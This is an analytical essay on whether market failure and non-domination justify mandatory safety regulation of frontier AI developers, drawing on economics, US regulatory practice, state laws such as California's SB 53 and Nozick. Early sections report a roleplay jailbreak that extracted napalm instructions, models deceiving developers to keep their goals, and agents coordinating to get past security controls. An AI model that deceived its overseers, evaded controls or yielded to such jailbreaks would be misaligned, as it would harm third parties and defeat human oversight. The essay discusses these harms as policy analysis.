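# Market failure and non-domination as justifications for mandatory AI safety regulation

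## The question and the structure of the argument

Mandatory AI safety regulation imposes legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These duties aim to prevent severe harm and are backed by penalties or a power to stop an activity. Whether a state is entitled to impose them is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about when the law may regulate risks that some people create for others. Economists usually approach it through market failure, where voluntary exchange leaves possible gains unrealised. Too little spending on safety can be an example. Republican political philosophers (named for a tradition of thought about freedom, not the American party) start from domination, the condition of living under a power that one does not control. Economists and republicans can favour the same rule for different reasons, but the difference matters when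 someone proposes to protect people by other means, such as insurance or paid testing.

### What frontier developers do, and what could go wrong

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use large amounts of data and computing power to adjust a model's numerical parameters, called weights, until it can write software, answer scientific questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. The developer then sells access to the model, gives the weights away or uses the model internally. Few firms can afford to train such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten and the cost at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Far more people are at risk from these systems, and many have no dealings with the companies. In this report, an "outsider"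 is someone who bears a developer's risks but is neither its customer nor its investor.

Some of the feared harms come from misuse, where a person uses a model for a destructive purpose. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe criminals who use AI to find weaknesses in software and write personalised phishing messages, and they worry that later systems could give instructions for acquiring biological weapons. The risk assessments available to them in mid-2024 had found that existing systems did not meaningfully raise the biological risk. The evidence on cyberattacks has since grown stronger. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists among the documented concerns models that have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but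 users have found ways around the refusals. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, describe a user who in 2023 obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story.

Loss of control does not require a malicious user. The system itself acts against the intentions of the people running it, for example by deceiving them, copying itself to other machines or acquiring resources until they can no longer stop it. Schuett and colleagues called such risks more speculative, and a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan could cite only preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to keep their original goals. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described a case outside the laboratory that year. It involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers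 share models, and hundreds of AI agents that coordinated, got past security controls and compromised third-party infrastructure. This falls far short of a system that nobody can shut down, but it does show that the failure of a developer's controls can affect other people's property.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, sets a threshold for severe harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from the control of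 its developer or user. New York adopted the same definition. The definition excludes much that people dislike about AI, such as bias, job losses and ordinary fraud, and the arguments that follow concern only the severe harms.

### Promises, incentives and duties

A company may take precautions because of a voluntary commitment, a conditional incentive or a legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the company can usually abandon without a penalty. Seven developers made such commitments at the White House in July 2023, and several have since published their own policies for extreme risks. A conditional incentive rewards good conduct without requiring it. For example, a government might buy only from developers that pass a certain test, or shield them from some lawsuits. A legal duty binds the company whether or not it agrees. A single measure can combine these forms. President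 Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of very large models to tell the government whether they followed certain technical standards. It did not require them to follow the standards, but Anderljung and Korinek expected that companies would prefer to be able to answer yes.

In the United States, California's SB 53 is the main frontier safety statute already in operation in early December 2026. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights from theft and manage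 models used only inside the company. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

SB 53 turned an industry custom into a legal obligation but left its content largely to the industry. Each developer decides what its framework contains and may loosen it later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve a model before release, and the Act creates no power to block one. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The Act's modest scope reflects the legislature's findings that the major developers were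 already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

Its coverage also has gaps. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the Act did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Losing control of a model, or having its weights stolen, changed or accessed without permission, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls falls into a separate category, but the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars can therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

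Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. The text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) follows California's law closely, with some tougher terms. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, fines rise to $3 million after a first violation, and a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership and contact details, so the filing requirement works as a register rather than a safety licence. In July 2026, Illinois followed with the first American state law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its audit and framework duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois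 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act imposes more substantive duties. As Schuett and colleagues summarise, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act identifies these models using a lower computing threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duties apply from August 2025 and the European Commission can fine providers from August 2026.

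Much else is promised but not required by law. Congress has passed no equivalent statute, and a draft federal bill that would override state laws on model development for three years had not been introduced. Developers in the United States still decide how dangerous a model must be before they hold it back, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

### The four-step argument

Behind most calls for mandatory rules there is an argument of roughly this form:

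1. Citizens have a claim to protection from severe risks that others impose on them, up to some threshold.
2. Private provision leaves them below that threshold.
3. A mandatory rule would bring them closer to it without a greater loss of the same kind.
4. So the rule is justified.

"Private provision" means protection that arises without a regulator's command, through company policies, competition, insurance or paid testing. Each of the three premises requires a different kind of support, and much confusion comes from offering the wrong kind.

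We need a theory to decide how much protection from risk people can claim. Almost everyone agrees that people have some claim against being poisoned by strangers, and almost nobody thinks they have a claim to a life without any risk from others, since that would rule out driving. Testing an AI model can't determine where between these the threshold lies. An economist would put it roughly at the point where another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. By that standard, removing a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $1 billion loss is worth up to $1 million a year. A republican theorist would ask who controls the risk. If a developer spends exactly the efficient amount on safety but could cut the budget tomorrow without answering to anyone, the republican may well object, even though the economist would not.

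Showing whether private provision falls short requires evidence about protection. California's finding that companies reported unevenly is relevant but indirect, because the quality of a company's reporting may not match the safety of its systems. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence that safeguards fail, but they do not show how large the remaining risk is or how much of it insurers and courts would remove on their own. Ziosi and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for legislators an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench bad policy and waiting may leave people open to serious harm.

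The argument also needs a comparison, because even if companies protect people badly, officials might do worse. Anderljung and Korinek favour strong regulation but concede that it could concentrate the market. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The phrase "of the same kind" means that an advocate must use the same measure throughout the comparison. Someone who defends a rule by its effect on welfare has to count the useful products it delays, and someone who defends it as a protection against uncontrolled power has to count the power it gives the regulator.

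The comparison also depends on the rule. A duty to disclose imposes a relatively small burden and produces some of the missing evidence, which helps explain its appeal across the political spectrum. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that reducing uncertainty is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. Requiring a licence to release a model could prevent much more harm, but it relies on the regulator's judgment and does more damage when that judgment is bad. Evidence that justifies disclosure may therefore fall well short of justifying a licence.

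The conclusion is also ambiguous. "The rule is justified" can mean that the state *may* impose it, so that doing so is within its authority and wrongs nobody. It can also mean that the state *must* impose it, so that failing to do so wrongs the people left unprotected. For example, a city may build a swimming pool, but it must keep cholera out of the water supply. The four steps support at most the claim that the state may impose the rule, and only if nothing else forbids it, such as a constitutional limit or a right of the developer's.

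Showing that the state has a duty to regulate takes more than showing that it is permitted to. Citizens must have a claim against the state, not only against the companies. The state must also be able to carry out the rule competently, and no other measure can be sufficient to discharge the duty. If compulsory insurance would also bring people up to the threshold, the state might have to adopt one or the other, but it would not have to adopt this rule. Opponents of a rule can therefore accept that the state may adopt it and deny that it must, and showing only that it may does not answer them.

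### Economic and political reasons together

These arguments usually appear together in the policy literature. Schuett and colleagues give three reasons why governments should not rely on the industry to regulate itself. First, developers' incentives are not fully aligned with the public interest, so market pressure will probably lead them to underinvest in safety, particularly if they believe the race is winner-take-all. Second, frontier systems produce negative externalities, costs that fall on people outside the transaction, and some of these could exceed what a developer can pay in compensation. Third, the technology is likely to transform society, and democratic governments ought to have a say in how companies develop and deploy it.

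The points about incentives and externalities are both economic, and they overlap, since developers underinvest in safety partly because much of the harm would fall on others. The democratic point is different. If a liability system made every developer pay in full for the harm it caused, the economic complaint would largely disappear, but the public would have no more say over what the companies built. Conversely, well-informed voters could decide after a fair debate not to regulate the industry, which would give the public its say but leave the externalities in place.

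Schuett and colleagues conflate two standards even within the economic part. They want government either to reduce the costs to society to "an acceptable level" or to make developers bear them. A company that pays for all the damage it does meets the second standard by internalising the cost, but the damage may still be more than anyone should have to accept, and money cannot compensate people who have died. Anderljung and Korinek likewise move from dangerous capabilities and competitive pressure to the claim that the public should have a say, without noting that they have changed the subject. California's legislators put accountability, competition and public trust into one sentence of their findings.

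This is sensible enough for a coalition that wants a bill passed, since supporters need not agree on their reasons, but it is less satisfactory as a justification. If the case rests on underinvestment, proof that insurers can correct the underinvestment would defeat it. The same proof would not defeat a case based on the public's claim to control the risks it runs, but defenders of that case would have to explain why the public can control a regulator's power more easily than a company's.

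## Market failure as a reason to regulate

In economic terms, the market for frontier AI has failed if developers, left to themselves, spend less on safety than it is worth. This claim needs a benchmark, because identifying an unrealised gain requires some idea of what a working market would have achieved.

### The efficiency benchmark

Economists call an allocation of resources efficient, or Pareto efficient, when no feasible change would benefit one person without harming another. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu showed in 1951 that competitive markets reach such an allocation when no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, everyone knows what they are trading, and there is a market for everything that anyone cares about.

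To prove this, suppose that some alternative would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann would prefer what she gets under the alternative to what she bought, so she must have been unable to afford it at market prices. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now, or they could have bought it and had money left over for something better. In total, the alternative therefore costs more than people currently spend. But their spending equals the full value of what the economy owns and produces, and profit-seeking firms have already chosen the most valuable production plans, so the alternative is impossible.

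The proof fails if the thing Ann wants is not for sale. She might be willing to pay for a lower chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack on her local hospital, but nobody sells that. We therefore cannot infer from her not buying it that she could not afford it or that it would not be worth the cost.

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses this benchmark in its guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024), which define a market failure as an allocation by the free market that is not economically efficient. The common causes it lists are externalities, overuse of shared resources, too few public goods, market power, and inadequate or unequal information. Market power matters less for safety, because a monopolist restricts sales to raise the price, which would, if anything, reduce the harm from a dangerous product.

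No real market meets all the conditions, so critics have long complained that the test is too easy to pass. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on OMB's Draft Report to Congress* (2003) objected that officials were treating market failure as both necessary and sufficient for regulation, and had set off a search for imperfections by comparing real markets with a "utopian" one. The objection is right that market failure is not sufficient. The following year, the White House's *Economic Report of the President* (2004) accepted that a rule's own costs, including lost innovation and new barriers to competition, must be weighed against the benefit of correcting the failure. An advocate of AI rules therefore has to show that a market failure exists and is large enough for the benefit of correcting it to outweigh those costs.

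### Harm to outsiders

The *Economic Report* illustrates a negative externality with a power plant that sells electricity to willing customers and pollutes the air of people who may not be customers. Similarly, an AI developer might sell access to a model that a customer then uses to attack a bank or a water system. The people who lose their savings or water supply had no part in the sale, and the subscription price reflects the cost of computing and staff but not their losses.

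Some harms to third parties do not count as market failures. If a cheap translation model takes work from a translator, the translator loses income, but the customers who used to pay more gain at least as much. Economists treat this as a transfer, not an inefficiency, however hard it is on the translator. By contrast, a cyberattack destroys value and transfers only what the attacker steals.

A simple model shows how far a developer's incentives can fall short. The developer chooses a level of care, x, which costs c(x). More care lowers p(x), the chance of a disaster that does damage D. Society as a whole does best by minimising the cost of care plus the expected damage:

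c(x) + p(x)·D

A court cannot collect more than the developer's assets, A. So even a developer that expects to be held liable for everything minimises a smaller sum, where min(D, A) is whichever of the two is lower:

c(x) + p(x)·min(D, A)

As before, the efficient level of care is where the last dollar spent on it prevents a dollar of expected damage. The developer counts only its own expected losses, so if D is greater than A, it spends too little on care. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the problem of the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay for the full harm.

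Dean Ball, who co-wrote the entity-based proposal with Ramakrishnan, opposes almost all AI regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic risks, partly for this reason. In Ball's example, from Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a malicious user of an Anthropic model carries out a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, while Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending an extra $10 billion on precautions would cut the chance of such a disaster from 1% to 0.5% over the life of a model.

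| | Cost of extra care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society, without the care | $0 | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Society, with the care | $10 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| Developer, without the care | $0 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Developer, with the care | $10 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion |

The care costs $10 billion and prevents $25 billion of expected damage, so society should want it. The developer declines because the care would save it only $4 billion.

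This developer would pay $3 billion for the same reduction in risk, because it has $800 billion to lose. The market fails only for precautions that cost between $4 billion and $25 billion, so Ball's conclusion that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes if doing so costs them money now is a bit too strong. Ball's point that a catastrophe might destroy the company even if nobody sued is more convincing. In that case, the threat of a bigger judgment gives the developer no additional reason to be careful.

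The shortfall also depends on the size of the company. California counts $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic. Under full liability, a company with $800 billion would take efficient care against a loss of that size, but a start-up with $100 million would not. California nevertheless puts most of its duties on developers with large revenues. This makes sense if only rich companies can build the most dangerous models, but it can't be justified by saying that rich companies have the weakest incentives, since the economic model implies the opposite.

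This analysis favors the market because it assumes that victims can identify the developer, prove their case and collect damages. In practice, courts and insurers may work less well than this, or insurers may work better by requiring precautions in advance.

### Coase's reply

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that an externality need not cause inefficiency. If an activity harms someone by more than it is worth to the party doing it, the victim can offer that party money to stop, and both will gain. As long as the law clearly defines who holds which right and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome. Who holds the right affects who pays, but it does not affect how much care the parties take, leaving aside the effects of the payments on people's wealth.

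Such a bargain is possible with the figures above. The developer's assets cover $800 billion of the damage, so outsiders bear the other $4.2 trillion. The extra care would save them half a percent of that, or $21 billion. It would cost the developer $10 billion and save it $4 billion, so the developer needs $6 billion to break even. Any payment between $6 billion and $21 billion leaves both sides better off. If the outsiders are the world's 8 billion people, the minimum payment is 75 cents each, for protection worth about $2.60 each.

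Nobody will make this offer, even though it is a good one. Finding each person, explaining the risk and collecting the money would cost far more than 75 cents. Each person would also do better to let the others pay, because the protection covers everyone and one missing contribution changes nothing. Even if somebody raised the money, the outsiders could not easily check that the developer had taken the precautions they had paid for. They would then have to make a similar deal with every other developer, and the payments would give every developer a reason to propose something dangerous.

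Bargaining would also fail if outsiders had a right not to be exposed, because the developer would need permission from all of them, and any one person could hold out for an enormous price. Children and people not yet born could not give permission. So with billions of outsiders, whether developers impose the risk freely or do not operate depends almost entirely on who the law initially gives the right to.

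In "The Problem of Social Cost", Coase accepts that government regulation may improve matters when a harm such as smoke affects so many people that bargaining is expensive. He adds that regulation also has costs, and that the best response to some harms is to put up with them. For AI, then, the argument answers the objection that private bargaining could solve the problem, but it does not show that any particular public action is worth taking.

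### Safety research that rivals can copy

Some safety work is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues contrast public goods with ocean fish, which anyone may catch but which run out, and with academic journals, which can serve any number of readers but can shut out those who do not pay. They suggest that protection from the risks of advanced AI is a public good, like disease eradication. They expect markets to supply too little of this protection because a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit, and because each actor can wait for others to invest.

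Suppose, using invented figures, that a new method for detecting deception in models would cost $30 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, but no single developer will pay for it, and each hopes another will. If the method were worth $40 million to one of them, that company would develop it alone and the others would benefit for free. This may happen fairly often with only a handful of very large developers. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about powerful states, which may provide a global public good because their own share of the benefit is large enough.

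A developer could also keep its method secret. Secrecy restores some of the incentive to do the research, but it wastes much of the method's value, because rivals that could have used it at no extra cost go without it. Some safety work is also not a public good. When a company protects its own servers against theft, outsiders benefit, but rivals cannot copy that protection.

If the problem is that nobody pays for research, the obvious answer is public funding or a research body that developers finance jointly. A legal duty to take precautions does not directly produce new methods, and a duty to publish every method could reduce the reward for inventing one. Sharing methods can spread danger too, according to Blomquist and colleagues, because some safety techniques also make models more capable.

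### Buyers who cannot judge a model

Markets also work badly when sellers know much more than buyers. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can happen with used cars. If buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, they will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars withdraw them at that price, the average quality falls, and the price falls again. A hospital choosing between AI models has a similar problem. It can see how well each model summarises patient notes, but probably not whether the model would leak records under a sophisticated attack, or how many warning signs the developer found and ignored. If the hospital cannot recognise the safer model, it will not pay extra for it, and the safer developer cannot recover its costs.

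Testing and disclosure can help buyers protect their own interests, but they do much less for outsiders. Suppose the hospital learned everything about a model, including that criminals could use the same model to attack power stations. The hospital would still have little commercial reason to choose another, because switching would barely affect the chance of such an attack and most of the damage would fall on others. Better information makes the prices buyers pay reflect the risks to themselves, but it does not correct the externality unless somebody other than the buyer, such as a court or a regulator, can use the information too.

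### The official American test

Federal agencies in the United States have worked under an official version of the market-failure test since President Clinton signed Executive Order 12866 in 1993. The order limits agencies to rules that are required by law, needed to interpret the law, or made necessary by a "compelling public need", such as "material failures of private markets" to protect health, safety, the environment or well-being.

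The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 tells agencies how to carry out the analysis. According to EPA (2010), the 2003 version discusses externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a Q&A from the Department of Transportation's website, confirms that the circular also accepts other compelling needs, such as improving how government works. The Q&A also cites a 2011 order that lets agencies consider fairness and human dignity, even when they cannot quantify them. Market failure is therefore the standard way to pass the official test, but agencies can use other justifications.

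Both documents are in force in early December 2026, though the circular has changed twice. The Biden administration replaced it with a longer version in November 2023. President Trump ordered the 2003 text restored in January 2025 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and the budget office restored it the next month (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Trump also revoked Biden's 2023 amendments to the review process (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). Order 12866 itself survived, and officials were still applying it in July 2026, as shown by *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. Since February 2025, the order has also covered rules from independent agencies (Graham and Noe, *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, 2026).

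A federal AI safety rule would also face political and judicial obstacles. Under the January 2025 order, an agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten old ones for repeal, whatever market failure the new rule corrects. Rules on national security are exempt, which gives officials a reason to describe AI risks in those terms. Graham and Noe, who both worked in the review office under George W. Bush, describe a line of cases in which courts struck down rules because agencies had not properly weighed costs against benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good.

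None of this binds legislatures. California, New York and Illinois did not have to show a market failure to federal officials, and Congress would not have to either. If Congress ordered an agency to write safety rules for frontier developers, those rules would count as required by law.

### A model of release and approval

The model of care assumes that everyone agrees on the chance of disaster. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption and ask which policy then works best. Their model has one developer, many identical households and two periods, representing the short and long run. A household that uses the AI system gains from it but may also be harmed by its own use. Each user also imposes a small harm on everyone, including the developer. The size of these harms is uncertain at first. The developer can learn more about them by releasing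 the system to a limited group in the first period, and a larger group makes learning more likely. In the second period, it can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

Without regulation, the developer releases too much. In an economy of 100 people, made up of 99 households and the developer, suppose that using the system is worth $100 to each household after subtracting any expected harm to itself. The developer can charge the full $100, so it releases the system to one more user if the harm that user does to the developer alone is below $100. But one more user harms all 100 people, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the harm to each is below $1. If the harm to each person is between $1 and $100, the developer sells a product that does more harm than good.

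The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the developer for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues first consider a tax on actual damage after it occurs, which works like full liability. If the developer and society agree about the risks, this tax produces the ideal outcome. But the model assumes that the developer is more optimistic than society, so it expects a small bill. In the extreme case, a developer that is certain its product is harmless expects to pay nothing and ignores the tax. If the developer has limited liability, the tax fails even when the developer and society agree about the risks.

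The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This works well enough in the second period, when the regulator sets the tax at zero if the system is beneficial and takes all the revenue if it is not. In the testing period, however, an optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it values testing more than society does and recruits too many testers. To correct this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, but a developer that is asked has a reason to feign pessimism to lower its tax. A single tax rate set for the average developer will be wrong for most developers.

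Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough for immediate release. If not, it permits a test and caps the number of users. After the test, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as society would choose, so they all test up to the cap. The rule also works if developers have limited liability, or if households overlook the harm the system does to them. In the second case, the developer can charge more and the unregulated market performs even worse.

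This is the clearest economic argument for giving regulators the power to block releases, which none of the American state laws does. But it depends heavily on the regulator's beliefs about the risk. The model assumes that the regulator shares society's beliefs, and it measures welfare by them. If society overestimates the risk and the developer is right, the same rule keeps good products off the market. The contrast with taxes is also weaker than it appears, since Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that exceeded the cap would have the same effect.

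The testing stage fits some AI risks better than others. In the model, harm grows with the number of users and ends when the developer withdraws the system, but a developer that has published a system's weights cannot withdraw them. A limited release also reveals little about rare misuse. If one user in a million would attempt something catastrophic, a test with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. The model treats testing by experts who look for dangerous uses as equivalent to a trial release, but expert testing would be much more useful here. The model also doesn't cover harm from a system that escapes from the developer's computers before any release.

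### Choosing a remedy

EPA's 2010 guidelines suggest that the kind of market failure often points to the right remedy. If research is underfunded, the remedy is funding, and if buyers are ignorant, it is information. The kind of failure is less of a guide when outsiders are harmed, because the possible remedies include taxes, liability, compulsory insurance, mandatory precautions and approval before release. As the model above shows, the choice among these depends on who knows what. It also depends on how well officials would carry out the remedy, since public intervention can fail too.

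*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the Network Law Review, goes further and rejects the framework for AI. Its title borrows the philosopher Timothy Morton's word for things, such as global warming, that are too vast and spread out for anyone to observe whole. The essay argues that economists' remedies require an externality that can be traced to a source, whereas AI is becoming a global network of machines, institutions and people with no clear edges. It proposes building rules into the technology itself, for example through self-executing contracts. Its description of AI may fit the technology's effects on culture or the economy as a whole, but the essay concedes that any particular AI system is easy to locate and regulate, and frontier safety rules apply to particular systems built by a few known companies.

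### Whose losses count, and who pays

When economists assess efficiency, they measure a loss by what people would pay to avoid it. If 100,000 people would each pay $120 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $12 million to prevent one expected death, and analysts use that sum as the value of a statistical life. Federal departments have recently used figures of roughly this size. The method gives officials a consistent way to compare a safety rule's benefits with its cost. But what people would pay depends on how much money they have. Someone with $500 in savings cannot pay as much for safety as a millionaire, even if both value their lives equally.

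American agencies reduce this problem by using one average for everybody, but it remains in other ways. The 2023 circular let them give extra weight to losses to poorer people, but the 2003 version, which has since replaced it, has no such provision. The 2003 version also focuses on costs and benefits to people in the United States and counts effects abroad separately, although most of the outsiders whom a frontier model could harm live abroad. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes the tax specialists Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who complain that the required analysis gives poor guidance on tax and benefit rules because it ignores their distributional goals. AI safety rules have a different purpose, but they also affect who bears losses.

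The value placed on a risk can also depend on whether outsiders are asked what they would pay to avoid it or what payment they would accept to bear it. The first question assumes that the developer is entitled to impose the risk. The second may produce a much larger amount, because it isn't limited by what outsiders can afford, and some people would refuse a serious risk of death at any price. Economists can measure both amounts, at least roughly, but the idea of efficiency doesn't determine which one to use. That depends on whether the developer had a right to impose the risk or outsiders had a right to be free of it.

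Efficiency also doesn't require anyone to compensate the losers. A change is a Pareto improvement only if nobody loses, and hardly any public decision meets that standard. Cost-benefit analysis uses a looser one, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under it, the winners must gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Guerreiro and colleagues do something similar when they add up everyone's welfare and note that lump-sum transfers could produce any distribution. In their model, a government can make those transfers at no cost, but a real government may never make them.

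So a release can pass the test while leaving some people much worse off. If a model brings its developer and customers $60 billion and imposes $50 billion of expected losses on outsiders, releasing it is efficient even if the outsiders receive nothing. In the earlier example, after the developer has spent its $10 billion on care, outsiders still face a 0.5% chance of losing $4.2 trillion that nobody can repay. If any further precaution would cost more than it saved, an economist who cares only about efficiency has no reason to call for one or to ask whether the outsiders agreed to the risk.

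## Libertarian, Kantian and constitutional tests for stopping a risky activity

Libertarians do ask whether the outsiders agreed. They usually understand freedom as non-interference, meaning that people are free so long as nobody obstructs or coerces them. On this view, people may do what they like with their own bodies and property if they leave other people's alone, and the state may use force only against those who do not. A gain to a developer's customers cannot make up for violating an outsider's rights. The release that brought in $60 billion and cost outsiders $50 billion may therefore fail this test, although it passed the economist's.

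But non-interference also counts against the safety rule. A fine or a blocked release certainly interferes with the developer, while the risk may never interfere with anybody. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophic cyberattack. If the state blocks such models, 99 times out of 100 it coerces a company that was going to hurt no one. Comparing only the interferences that actually occur would rule out much safety law, including most drunk-driving law. But almost everything people do carries some risk to others, so counting every chance of harm as an interference would restrict too much, and a libertarian therefore needs a separate theory of risk.

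### Prohibition or compensation

The best-known attempt is chapter 4 of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a minimal state that does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with that person's consent. He then asks why the law should ever forbid crossing it without consent if the person who crosses pays full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had not happened.

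Part of the answer is deterrence. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch the offender, and G the gain from the offence. An offender who is caught pays compensation C, suffers the distress of a trial D, and covers the legal costs E. The offence is then worth committing, on average, whenever

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

If the gain is $10,000 and the three costs come to $30,000, the crime is profitable on average unless the chance of capture is above 25%. To deter the crime, the law has to add a penalty to the compensation. This matters for AI misuse because investigators may never trace an attack to the person behind it or to the model they used.

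Compensation after the event also divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a developer would pay up to $100 to expose someone to a risk, and that person would accept as little as $20. If they negotiated, they would settle somewhere in between. A rule that lets the developer impose the risk and pay $20 afterwards gives it the whole $80 surplus, and Nozick sees no reason why one side should get all of it.

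Nozick's most original argument is that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts that people fear even when they know they would be fully compensated. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour lucky, but someone who hears that a stranger may break their arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, will spend the month in dread. Even if the stranger compensates everyone he attacks, nobody compensates the people who were afraid but escaped. The argument does not cover every harm, since few people would dread the temporary and fully compensated loss of a car. An attack on a hospital or a water supply is surely more like the broken arm.

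Fear is an awkward basis for prohibition, though, because it can change while the danger stays the same. Nozick concedes that people who grew up among random dangers might learn to tolerate them, which would weaken the argument for prohibition. A frightening film could also strengthen the argument by persuading the public that a harmless technology was about to kill them.

A law forbidding every boundary crossing to which the victim has not agreed would punish honest accidents. It would also stop valuable activities whenever the actor could not find everyone affected or could not afford to negotiate with them all. Nozick would allow some of these activities, with compensation, if their benefits were great enough, but he admits that he has no precise principle for deciding how great the benefits must be.

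Risk makes the difficulty worse. One proposal is that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm to them, the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds a threshold. Because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, the threshold could be no higher than a penny. If a life is worth $12 million, a one-cent threshold forbids imposing any risk of death above about one in 1.2 billion. A year of ordinary driving around a small neighbourhood would probably impose a greater risk than that on everyone who lived there.

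Nozick also observes that trains may endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers. We allow trains because they are useful. Without a state, however, nobody has the authority to decide which risky activities are useful enough to allow.

### When nobody is left to compensate

Nozick considers three ways of treating a risky act. The law can prohibit it, even if it turns out to harm nobody. It can permit the act if the actor compensates those who are actually harmed. Or it can permit the act only if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not. Nozick also mentions Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks without compensation, because each gains the same liberty. That is a fair description of driving but not of frontier AI, since outsiders impose no comparable risk on the developer.

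Paying only the victims is the cheapest arrangement to run, but it fails if the payer runs out of money, as the developer does in Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, or if the victims are dead. Nozick's partial answer for deaths is that people could sell, while alive, the right to the money that would be due if the activity killed them. If someone has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed and the payment would be $12 million, that right is worth up to $120. A company could buy a million such rights and expect to collect on ten.

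Selling compensation claims in advance works only if the deaths are scattered, because no company would buy a claim that came due after a catastrophe had destroyed the developer, the courts and the company itself. For a risk of that kind, a promise to compensate the victims costs the developer nothing and is worth nothing to outsiders, so a law that required only that promise would in effect permit the activity without compensation. The remaining choices are to prohibit the activity or to make the developer pay everyone in advance.

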